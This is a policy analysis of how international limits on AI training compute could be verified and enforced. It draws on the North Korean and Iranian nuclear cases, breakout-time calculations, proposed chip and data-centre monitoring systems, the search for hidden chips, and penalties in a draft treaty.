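North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and brought its inspection agreement with the IAEA into force in April 1992. It then had to declare all its nuclear material and keep that material out of weapons. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it claimed to have separated on one occasion. Within months, the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, so it had probably made more than it admitted.

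In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's board formally found the country in non-compliance on 1 April, less than a year after inspections had started.

The Security Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. The following year the United States prepared sanctions and considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, which was dangerous because Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. Former President Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang helped revive negotiations. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

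The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards. North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon, expelled the inspectors in December, and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, but the Council took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the board first found a violation.

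People still disagree about the Agreed Framework. Its defenders point out that North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, which no threat had achieved. Critics reply that it rewarded a violator and postponed the inspection of the two waste sites, so nobody established how much plutonium was missing. Both are right about the facts, and which facts matter more depends on what would have happened without the deal. Quick and accurate detection of the violation did not prevent North Korea from building a bomb.

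### Iran: open breaches and a late finding

In its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% purity (a bomb needs about 90%) and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also put most of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into monitored storage. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. Separately, Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, required it to declare its nuclear material.

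The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran kept to its main limits. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits openly, and the IAEA confirmed this in July 2019. Iran argued that it was responding to the American withdrawal, so the two sides disagree about who broke the deal first. In February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran also stopped applying the rules that gave inspectors wider access. By 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

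The IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance over a separate breach, its failure to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The finding came on 12 June 2025, about six years after the problem arose. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day.

### How the snapback rule worked

The negotiators of the 2015 deal had foreseen that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. They therefore wrote a rule, now known as snapback, that turned the veto around. Security Council Resolution 2231 put it into law. It worked in four steps:

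1. A party to the deal takes its complaint to a joint commission of all the parties. The commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board can spend about 35 days on it.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, that party notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance", which starts a 30-day clock.
3. The Council votes on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
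4. Unless that resolution passes, the old sanctions return when the 30 days end.

Because the vote is on continuing sanctions relief, a single permanent member of the Security Council can bring the sanctions back with a veto, and no other member can veto their return.

The United States tried to use the snapback rule to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020. Nearly all the other Security Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the 2015 nuclear deal, and successive Council presidents declined to act. Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties to the deal, began the snapback process on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the rule was due to expire. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of fifteen votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four. The sanctions returned on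 28 September.

The snapback rule worked as intended, in that Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions, but they could refuse to help apply them. Iran says the snapback is illegal (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026), and Russia and China have opposed efforts to revive the UN committee on the Iran sanctions (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, Farrey called the restored resolutions a legal and operational reality (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Those resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment, but she also reported that the IAEA could not check whether it had.

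Snapback was also slow compared with AI training. Its last stage alone took 30 days, and the example site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

### What the strikes did to inspectors' access

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

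Inspectors then regained some access. In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against it. By February 2026, according to Newsday, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant still under construction. They had not seen any of the bombed sites. A second round of American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped the inspections again. The agency's next visit was in June, to the Bushehr power plant.

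A ceasefire memorandum that month briefly raised hopes. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) described 14 points of agreement in principle on ending the war. The 60-day deadline for a full deal passed without one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*.

The IAEA's statute requires its board to report a state to the Security Council after finding it non-compliant, but the board delayed reporting Iran. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists five meetings at which the board held back in the hope that Iran would cooperate. The board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The report brings no new sanctions by itself, according to IntelliNews, and Russia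 and China can veto any that the Council proposes. Both countries voted against the agenda when the Council met on the matter on 27 October, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

At the end of November 2026, IAEA inspectors could visit only Bushehr. They do not know where Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is, although they had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms before the war. They also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, where they had cancelled a planned check in June 2025. The IAEA has had to rely on commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the material. Western officials quoted in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) believe that much of the stock is now deep inside a mountain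 near Natanz.

Neither side seems close to compromising. The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium stockpile, while Iran refuses to send it abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran's nuclear chief argued on 29 November that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports. The Western governments reply that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors out.

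Inspections stopped at once after both rounds of attacks, which is strong evidence that the bombing caused the loss of access. But Iran had already restricted inspectors in 2021, when nobody was bombing it, and it cancelled the Cairo agreement over a diplomatic resolution. The strikes seem to have turned a partial loss of access into a nearly complete one. They also destroyed enrichment capacity that diplomacy had not removed. In terms of the formula, the strikes removed part of the gain from violating and imposed a heavy loss, but they also lowered p, the chance of detecting whatever Iran does next. A European official quoted by Khaleej Times thinks the campaign made the nuclear problem worse, while an American official in the same article insists that economic pressure is now working. Both spoke anonymously, and neither claim can be checked while the stock is unaccounted for.

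### Comparing the five cases

| Case | First evidence | Formal finding | Main response | What the violator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | July 1983 | January 1984, firmer in February 1985 | Diplomatic pressure, refusal to conclude new treaties | Halted work in 1987, agreed to dismantle in 1989 |
| 9M729 | Raised with Russia in 2013 | July 2014 | Talks, export restrictions, withdrawal in 2019 | Kept the missile |
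| Iraq | June 1991 | July 1991 | Inspections, sanctions, air strikes, invasion | Disarmed while hiding much of the record, shut inspectors out from 1998 to 2002 |
| North Korea | 1992 | April 1993 | Negotiated freeze, sanctions only after the test | Froze plutonium work until 2002, tested a device in 2006 |
| Iran | 2019 | June 2025 | Air strikes, snapback of sanctions | Shut inspectors out of almost every site |

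In all five cases somebody detected the violation before the violator had everything it wanted, but detection alone never corrected the violation. The record supports Iklé on this point. Harsher responses did not consistently work better. The Soviet Union corrected its violation without the use of force, and North Korea froze its plutonium work for eight years in exchange for oil. Force helped in Iraq while inspectors were there to follow it up, but it led to inspectors losing access in Iran, and in Iraq after 1998.

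What the violator wanted from the other side seems to have mattered at least as much. Gorbachev wanted arms cuts, and Kim Jong Il's government wanted fuel and reactors. Russia in 2019 wanted little that Washington was prepared to withhold. This suggests that a compute agreement would be easier to enforce if it gave each government a benefit that government would hate to lose, but five cases are too few to establish this.

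The time these findings took is more discouraging for AI. Even the fastest, against Iraq, came 20 days after the decisive evidence, even though inspectors were on site and the government had been defeated. By then, the example site would have completed about two-thirds of its training run.

### What treaty texts add

A larger set of treaties can show how governments have designed inspections, but not how well they worked. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 professionals, young researchers and students spent two days analysing it for lessons about AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015 by who carries out the inspections: the parties themselves, a new organisation, or an existing one.

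In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties among many states, an institution did the inspecting in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. Institutions also relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often. All ten clauses protecting a party's spy satellites and similar means from interference were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment.

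An American-Chinese agreement that followed the usual bilateral pattern would have no neutral inspectorate. Washington and Moscow had none in their disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, and Moscow denied each violation for years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as political. That is probably true, though Iran, Russia and China have dismissed the IAEA's findings that way. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also observe that governments tend not to request challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a suspected violator) when a great power backs the suspect. They suggest that unusual compute readings should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

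*Trust but Quantify*, a second paper from the same event, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, with the most weight on the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. The four highest scores went to START I (58.69), New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the Iran deal (48.82). The last two are the agreements whose breakdown is described above, so strong verification rules do not guarantee that a treaty survives. The study was designed to test whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification, not whether treaties survive. It found that more dangerous weapons do get stricter verification on average, by about 14 points, with many exceptions that depended on politics. Both this analysis and the earlier one from the same event were done quickly, and Wan and colleagues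 chose the weights in the score themselves.

The treaty database does not record violations, and the five cases include only violations that were detected, so successful cheating is missing from both. For example, the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme for most of two decades under a treaty without inspections, and Western governments learned its scale only after a scientist defected in 1989.

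The record also leaves out violations that were deterred. If ten governments consider cheating and the threat of a response stops nine, only the tenth appears in the record, and the threat looks useless. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that his agency had drawn safeguards conclusions for 179 states in the previous year, according to Anews. Some of those governments may have followed the rules because they feared the consequences, but many never wanted a bomb, and the inspection records don't show which were which.

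## How much warning inspection must give

A response to a prohibited training run has to take effect before the run ends, because afterwards the violator has the model. Arms control specialists call the time a violator needs to reach the prohibited result its breakout time. In nuclear diplomacy this usually means the time a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal set its limits to keep that time at a year or more. Governments could similarly gain time in a compute agreement by limiting how many chips a violator could switch to a prohibited run.

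### The timing rule

A response goes through four stages. Monitors detect that something is wrong. They or their governments then attribute it, which means establishing what happened and who was responsible. The injured government decides what to do, and its response needs time to take effect. An agreement gives enough warning only if these stages together take less time than the breakout:

T_detect + T_attribute + T_decide + T_effect < T_breakout.

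For a cap on total training compute, breakout time is easy to estimate:

T_breakout = F ÷ (n × s × u).

Here F is the prohibited total in FLOP, n is the number of chips, s is the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that speed the run achieves. With u at 0.4, as before, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days on the whole example site and about 289 days on a tenth of its chips.

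Suppose detection takes 30 days, attribution 14 and the decision 30, and the response needs 7 more to take effect, for a total of 81 days. These assumptions are not especially pessimistic. With monthly inspections, a violation that starts just after a visit can go unseen for 30 days, and the last stage of the snapback procedure against Iran alone took 30 days.

If the violator uses the whole site, the response arrives 52 days after the run has ended. If it can use only a tenth of the site, the response arrives 208 days before the run would end, when it is 28% complete. The violator then has a model trained with about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the cap. But if it keeps the partly trained model, it can resume later and finish in 208 days, so the response has to last.

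Better sensors alone would not make the whole site safe. Even if monitors noticed the run in its first minute, the other three stages would take 51 days. The governments would also have to speed up their own decisions, or keep most of the chips out of use.

The same rule gives the largest stock of chips that a violator could misuse without outrunning an 81-day response:

| Limit on a training run | Breakout time, whole site | Breakout time, a tenth of the site | Largest stock an 81-day response can handle |
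|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 2.9 days | about 360 H100-equivalents |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | 29 days | about 3,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 289 days | about 36,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 7.9 years | about 360,000 |

Real proposals cover this whole range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a fixed total of compute. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The strictest and most lenient limits differ by a factor of 1,000, and so do their breakout times.

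At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, no response can arrive in time, because the example site would finish the run in about seven hours, possibly before anyone in the other capital had read the alert. A limit this low requires making the chips physically unable to carry out the run, for example by leaving them without power or splitting them into groups too small to train a large model. A device that cut the power automatically might act in time, but it would also be a physical control, and both governments would have to trust it not to go off by mistake.

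Negotiators should also be careful with the 40% figure, because a developer that reached 60% of full speed would finish the run of 10^26 FLOP in 19 days instead of 29. A safe agreement would use the shortest breakout time that engineers on either side consider plausible.

### Why the margin shrinks over time

An agreement that passes this test when governments sign it may fail a few years later. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent every year. Training such a model on a tenth of the example site would take 289 days at first, about 145 days after one year, and about 72 days after two. Training would then take less than the 81-day response time, even though nobody had added a chip or broken a rule.

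*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem more formally, as a pause between a leading developer and a follower who starts six months behind and could catch up by breaking the pause. As compute grows, the follower needs less time to catch up, and the monitoring needed to deter it rises in inverse proportion to that time. In the main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

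In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, monitoring can deter a breakout for about 19 months. Under two less favourable sets of assumptions, that falls to about 11 and 12 months. These figures depend on invented parameters and are poor forecasts, but the direction is the same in every variant where deterrence works at the start. Governments therefore have a reason to invest in verification early, since cheaper monitoring and faster responses both extend the period in the model. Between near equals, these improvements can determine whether an agreement is possible at all. If monitoring costs half as much, the two sides can start an agreement as long as catching up takes at least 3.45 months. The equally equipped follower takes 4.4 months, which is then long enough.

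### Six layers of verification

Engineers can do more to shorten detection than any other stage. The most detailed survey of the options is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers that draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It covers the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, so it applies far better to a cap of 10^26 FLOP than to one of 10^24.

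A verifier has to establish four things: that a developer has described its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no unknown data centres. A violator will look for the weakest of these four checks, so a regime is about as strong as that check. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four. The speeds in the table are inferred from how each layer works.

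| Layer | What it observes | Likely speed of detection | Readiness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code and data on each chip, recorded in signed logs | Hours to days | Basic versions exist, but probably would not withstand a hostile state | Work on chips without secure features |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Hours to days | Engineers could add some to existing hardware; the strongest need redesigned parts | Work that does not cross a tapped link |
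| Analog sensors, with re-running of samples | Physical signs of use, such as power draw | Days | Needs new sensors, better analysis and secure computers for the re-runs | Violations smaller than the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever employees know | Unpredictable | Usable at short notice | Projects with a few loyal staff |
| Interviews with staff | Admissions and contradictions | At most the time between interviews, if someone slips | Usable at short notice | People who lie well |
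| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Unpredictable | Already in use | Unknown; findings are also hard to prove to third parties |

The layers that depend on people are ready but cannot guarantee a detection time. An employee might report a violation on the first day or never. Whistleblowers therefore raise p, the chance of detection in the earlier formula, but do not put the upper limit on T_detect that the timing rule requires. The technical layers could set such a limit because they record continuously, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around them until there is much more research and testing.

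The technical layers would also take time to install. Because engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, making chips trustworthy might mean replacing them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors are easier to add. The example site would need 100,000 sensors at one per chip, or 1,000 at one per rack if the inspecting side accepts a larger margin of error.

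Large AI projects employ enough people to make leaks likely. The papers that introduced GPT-4 and Google's Gemini listed 287 and 1,254 contributors. Baker and colleagues warn that leaks may become less likely as AI takes over engineering work, though data centres will probably still need people to build and maintain them.

To help with attribution, they also suggest that an agreement could require cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could notice before foreign inspectors do. If Beijing or Washington reported a company on its own territory, that would suggest the company had acted alone. If inspectors found the run first, the government's failure to report it would count against the government, although it could have missed the violation through incompetence. Such a rule might save some of the 14 days in the example.

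### Adding monitors to existing data centres

Governments that needed to act quickly could not wait for a new generation of chips. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2026, outlines a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. The aim is to install it within weeks or months for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware.

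The design keeps the recording of evidence separate from its examination:

1. The operator groups its AI servers inside a guarded perimeter, so that data can enter and leave only through monitored links.
2. Network taps on these links copy the traffic and compute hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the data. Only the hashes go to the other government. The operator computes the same hashes, to confirm that the taps send out nothing else.
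3. The operator stores the original data, or keeps the means to reproduce it, along with a list of what each part contains.
4. The other government later picks hashes at random and asks the operator to account for them. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
5. At least three computers, trusted by the operator, the other government and a third party respectively, repeat the original computation and check it against the rules. A short verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

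The third computer and the repeated checks are needed because neither government would trust a chip the other supplied. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

Random sampling makes the workload manageable. If a share p of the recorded work is prohibited, and every check of prohibited work recognises it, the chance that n checks find at least one violation is

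1 − (1 − p)^n.

Cankaya calculates that 300 checks have about a 95% chance of exposing violations that make up 1% of the work, however large the data centre is. If a prohibited run used a tenth of the example site and auditors sampled work in proportion to the compute it used, 29 checks would give the same chance. At 100 checks a day, auditors would probably find the run on the first day, instead of taking 30 days. The total response time would fall from 81 days to 52, which is still too slow for the whole site.

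Training, which a training cap is supposed to limit, is harder to monitor than the use of a trained model. A group of a few hundred chips can run a trained model for customers on its own and exchanges fairly little data with the outside world. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Cankaya writes that monitoring a training run would require either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on its fastest internal links, and engineers have yet to establish whether such taps are practical.

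Small perimeters could still help by lengthening breakout time. A closed group of 300 H100-equivalents would need about 26 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and about 96 days for one of 10^24 FLOP. A violator combining many groups would have to send training data across the monitored links. Dividing a site this way is a form of physical prevention that would let the site keep serving customers.

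Declared training runs are easier to check than undeclared ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart expect verifiers to re-run parts of a training run to confirm the developer's record of it, then inspect that record for breaches. The developer would also have to prove that the model in use came from the declared run. These checks can expose a false declaration, but they usually happen after training, so by themselves they do little to speed up a response.

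No one has built the whole system. Stock exchanges and security agencies already use network taps, but several other parts exist only as prototypes or proposals. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks readers to point out its mistakes. Open questions include how to install the taps securely and how to tell a technical fault from a violation. The system covers only the data centres where engineers have installed it.

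### Inspectors inside the laboratory

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (5 August 2026) argues that verification doesn't have to wait for new devices. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

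Inspectors with this access could see more than a power meter can. They could check rules about the purpose of research, such as a ban on letting AI systems develop their successors on their own, or a limit on post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product). According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already log their experiments and computing jobs, so showing inspectors these records would require little new technology.

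Whole-lab inspection could also be fast. A job that occupies most of a data centre would appear in the logs on the day it starts. Employees would probably have discussed the run and prepared data for it weeks earlier, so attentive inspectors might give warning before the breakout clock starts. None of the purely technical methods offers warning that early.

The host government could expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002. The other side would notice the expulsion at once and have little trouble attributing it. But in the example, the decision and the response would still take 37 days, and the whole site would need only 29 to finish the run. Inspectors' access gives dependable warning only if few enough chips are ready to run on the day the inspectors leave.

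### Whether human inspectors are enough

AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors could verify a slowdown now and that only political will is missing. Most of the sceptics it answers think governments would refuse any inspection that exposed trade secrets, and that the technology for protecting those secrets is not yet robust. It replies that little is left to protect, because employees move between companies and publish their research, and states can steal much of the rest through spies and cyberattacks.

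Cankaya starts from nearly the opposite premise. The MIRI design keeps confidential data inside the data centre and avoids manual inspection wherever possible, both to protect secrets and because the system would screen millions of workloads a day. But it still relies on guards, records of everyone who enters, and random inspections of the equipment, because nobody can yet make hardware that reveals every attempt at tampering.

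Baker and colleagues take a position between them. They agree that methods based on people are the quickest to introduce, but they consider the reliability of these methods unclear and would like several independent layers.

AI Frontiers is probably right about detecting violations of a 10^26 FLOP cap at a known site. A run that keeps most of 100,000 chips busy for a month is hard to hide from inspectors who read the job records and can enter the building. Its case is weaker for rules that a company can break with little compute, and for records that only the inspected company controls. Inspectors would want an independent check on those records, such as a measurement of the site's power use.

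The argument about secrets is less convincing. A government may know that spies take some of its companies' secrets and still refuse to hand over the rest, especially if the same companies work for its military. AI Frontiers points out that Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build better ones, whereas someone who reads a laboratory's code learns how to build better AI. How much exposure to accept is a political decision that neither of the two governments has made.

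The governments could also adopt the two proposals in sequence. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could secure a slowdown for years while engineers develop better tools. If the governments were worried enough to accept that exposure, they could start with inspectors and replace some of them as monitoring devices proved reliable.

### Chips outside any declared site

Neither whole-lab inspection nor the MIRI monitors cover undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, examined this gap in July 2026 and divided chip control into three problems: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites.

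The figures on existing chips come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its catalogue of large data centres accounts for 15%, or about 3 million, of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Sales and company records link 15.7 million chips to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Most of the chips in the other 85% are surely in ordinary commercial use rather than hidden. The catalogue covers only large sites that researchers could confirm from public sources. Intelligence agencies may know where many of the remaining chips are. But inspectors need to know where chips are as well as who owns them, and the number that remain unlocated is large compared with what a violator would need. If 1% of the 4.5 million chips were at one undeclared site, and each was as fast as an H100, they could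 complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 64 days.

Satellites can find the largest sites without the host's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because cooling equipment of that size looks unusual on an otherwise modest building. This limit rests on a single study, in which software searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish how small a site satellites could find with more effort. The 10 MW limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to be harder if someone is.

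As the compute needed for a violation falls, they expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other two kinds of control. Smaller sites use less distinctive equipment, employ fewer people and leave fewer records, and there are many more places to search. The estimates they cite are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 0.1 MW site draws about as much power as many ordinary commercial buildings.

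The other two controls depend less on the size of the limit. In a declared data centre, inspectors watch each chip whatever the limit is, and as a last resort the operator can cut the power to the whole building. Besides TSMC, new chips depend on ASML, the sole maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could track new chips from the factory to a monitored site, though more tracking errors would matter as the limit fell. If that tracking worked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

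The timing rule suggests that the search would start to fail if the limit were below about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At that limit, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would finish a run in 51 days, which is also how long attribution, decision and response take in the example. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the run would take 289 days, which leaves 238 days to find the site by other means. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the run would take only 29 days, so the response would be too late even if someone discovered the site on the first day. Governments would then have to find such a site before the run began, for example while workers were building it, or respond faster.

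Two of the four proposed limits are below this point. Their supporters would need either much better ways of finding small sites or great confidence in the first declaration of chips. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten count 15 kinds of measures for controlling monitored chips in the eight proposals and only 8 for finding hidden ones. They still do not recommend moving all research to the search for hidden sites, since progress there may be harder.

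## Penalties short of force and who may trigger them

When monitors report a possible violation, the affected government needs a response it can use at once, before it knows whether anyone has cheated, and stronger measures in case cheating is confirmed. The peaceful options range from sending a written question to cutting off the supply of chips. The milder ones are useful mainly because they do little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

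### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, has written a full treaty text that contains many of these options. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think it could plausibly lead to human extinction, so their limits are far stricter than a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

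| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run below the prohibited size | Above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be at a declared, monitored site |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about three times the prohibited amount of compute for its V3 model. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own a cluster that the draft would cover. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them to declared sites.

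An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the technical rules. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General, and either Council member could veto the body's decisions.

A government with a concern notifies the other side, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Council can call a challenge inspection. If the Council then finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft also allows force, but except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first. Scher and colleagues concede that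 the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Questions, inspections and a temporary power-off

A request for clarification is easy to make, and nobody can block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused state ten days to answer, and the MIRI draft gives it five. But the reply might be false, and even in five days the example site would complete about 17% of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

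Challenge inspections produce better evidence. Under the draft, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, and both it and the accuser must approve the inspectors.

The draft's weakness is that an inspection requires consensus in the Council, so in a two-member Council, China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own data centres. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it within 12 hours. Even under that rule, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

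The draft's timetable also works much better for slow violations than for fast ones. Waiting for an explanation and then for access takes about six days, even if the Council decides instantly. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors could arrive in time. The whole example site would reach that total in seven hours, so at large declared sites the draft has to rely on continuous monitoring and inspectors already there.

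Temporarily powering off the chips in a suspect hall pauses any training run on them, so investigators can take a week without giving the violator a week of training. If the investigators find nothing, the operator can switch the hall back on. A related clause in the draft requires operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify.

Suppose the suspect hall holds 100 of the example site's 1,000 racks, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. These would cost about $310 million at the 2025 price of an H100. If that cost is spread over a four-year working life, two idle weeks waste about $3 million, plus whatever business the operator loses. Governments could agree in advance to compensate an operator who turns out to be innocent. But the accused side controls the switch, so its government can block a power-off by refusing, and the other side needs a way to confirm that the hall is powered off.

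### Suspending benefits and supplies

A government can also withhold a benefit the agreement gave the other side, such as joint research or easier access to chips. The MIRI draft treats chip supply as a benefit of membership. Sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders carry a presumption of denial. Sales of chip-making equipment always need the Council's consent, because a factory can produce chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement.

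The government that controls such a benefit can suspend it in days or weeks without anyone's permission. An order to cut off chip supplies altogether may take a day to write, but it is slower to have an effect because the chips already in the violator's data centres keep working. The example site can finish its run in 29 days without any new chips.

An embargo also has less effect if the violator makes its own chips. Suppose a country has AI chips with a total capacity of 100 units and adds 50 units a year. If it imports all its new chips, a year-long embargo leaves it with 100 units instead of 150, a third less. If it imports only 34% of them, the embargo leaves it with 133, or 11% less.

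China is moving towards the second position. The market researcher IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators delivered in China in the first half of 2026, according to Impacto Castex's *Nvidia cae al 34% del mercado de chips de IA en China*. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, or 34%, and its deliveries were down 44% from a year earlier. Huawei supplied 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nine of the eleven Chinese makers in the survey increased their deliveries.

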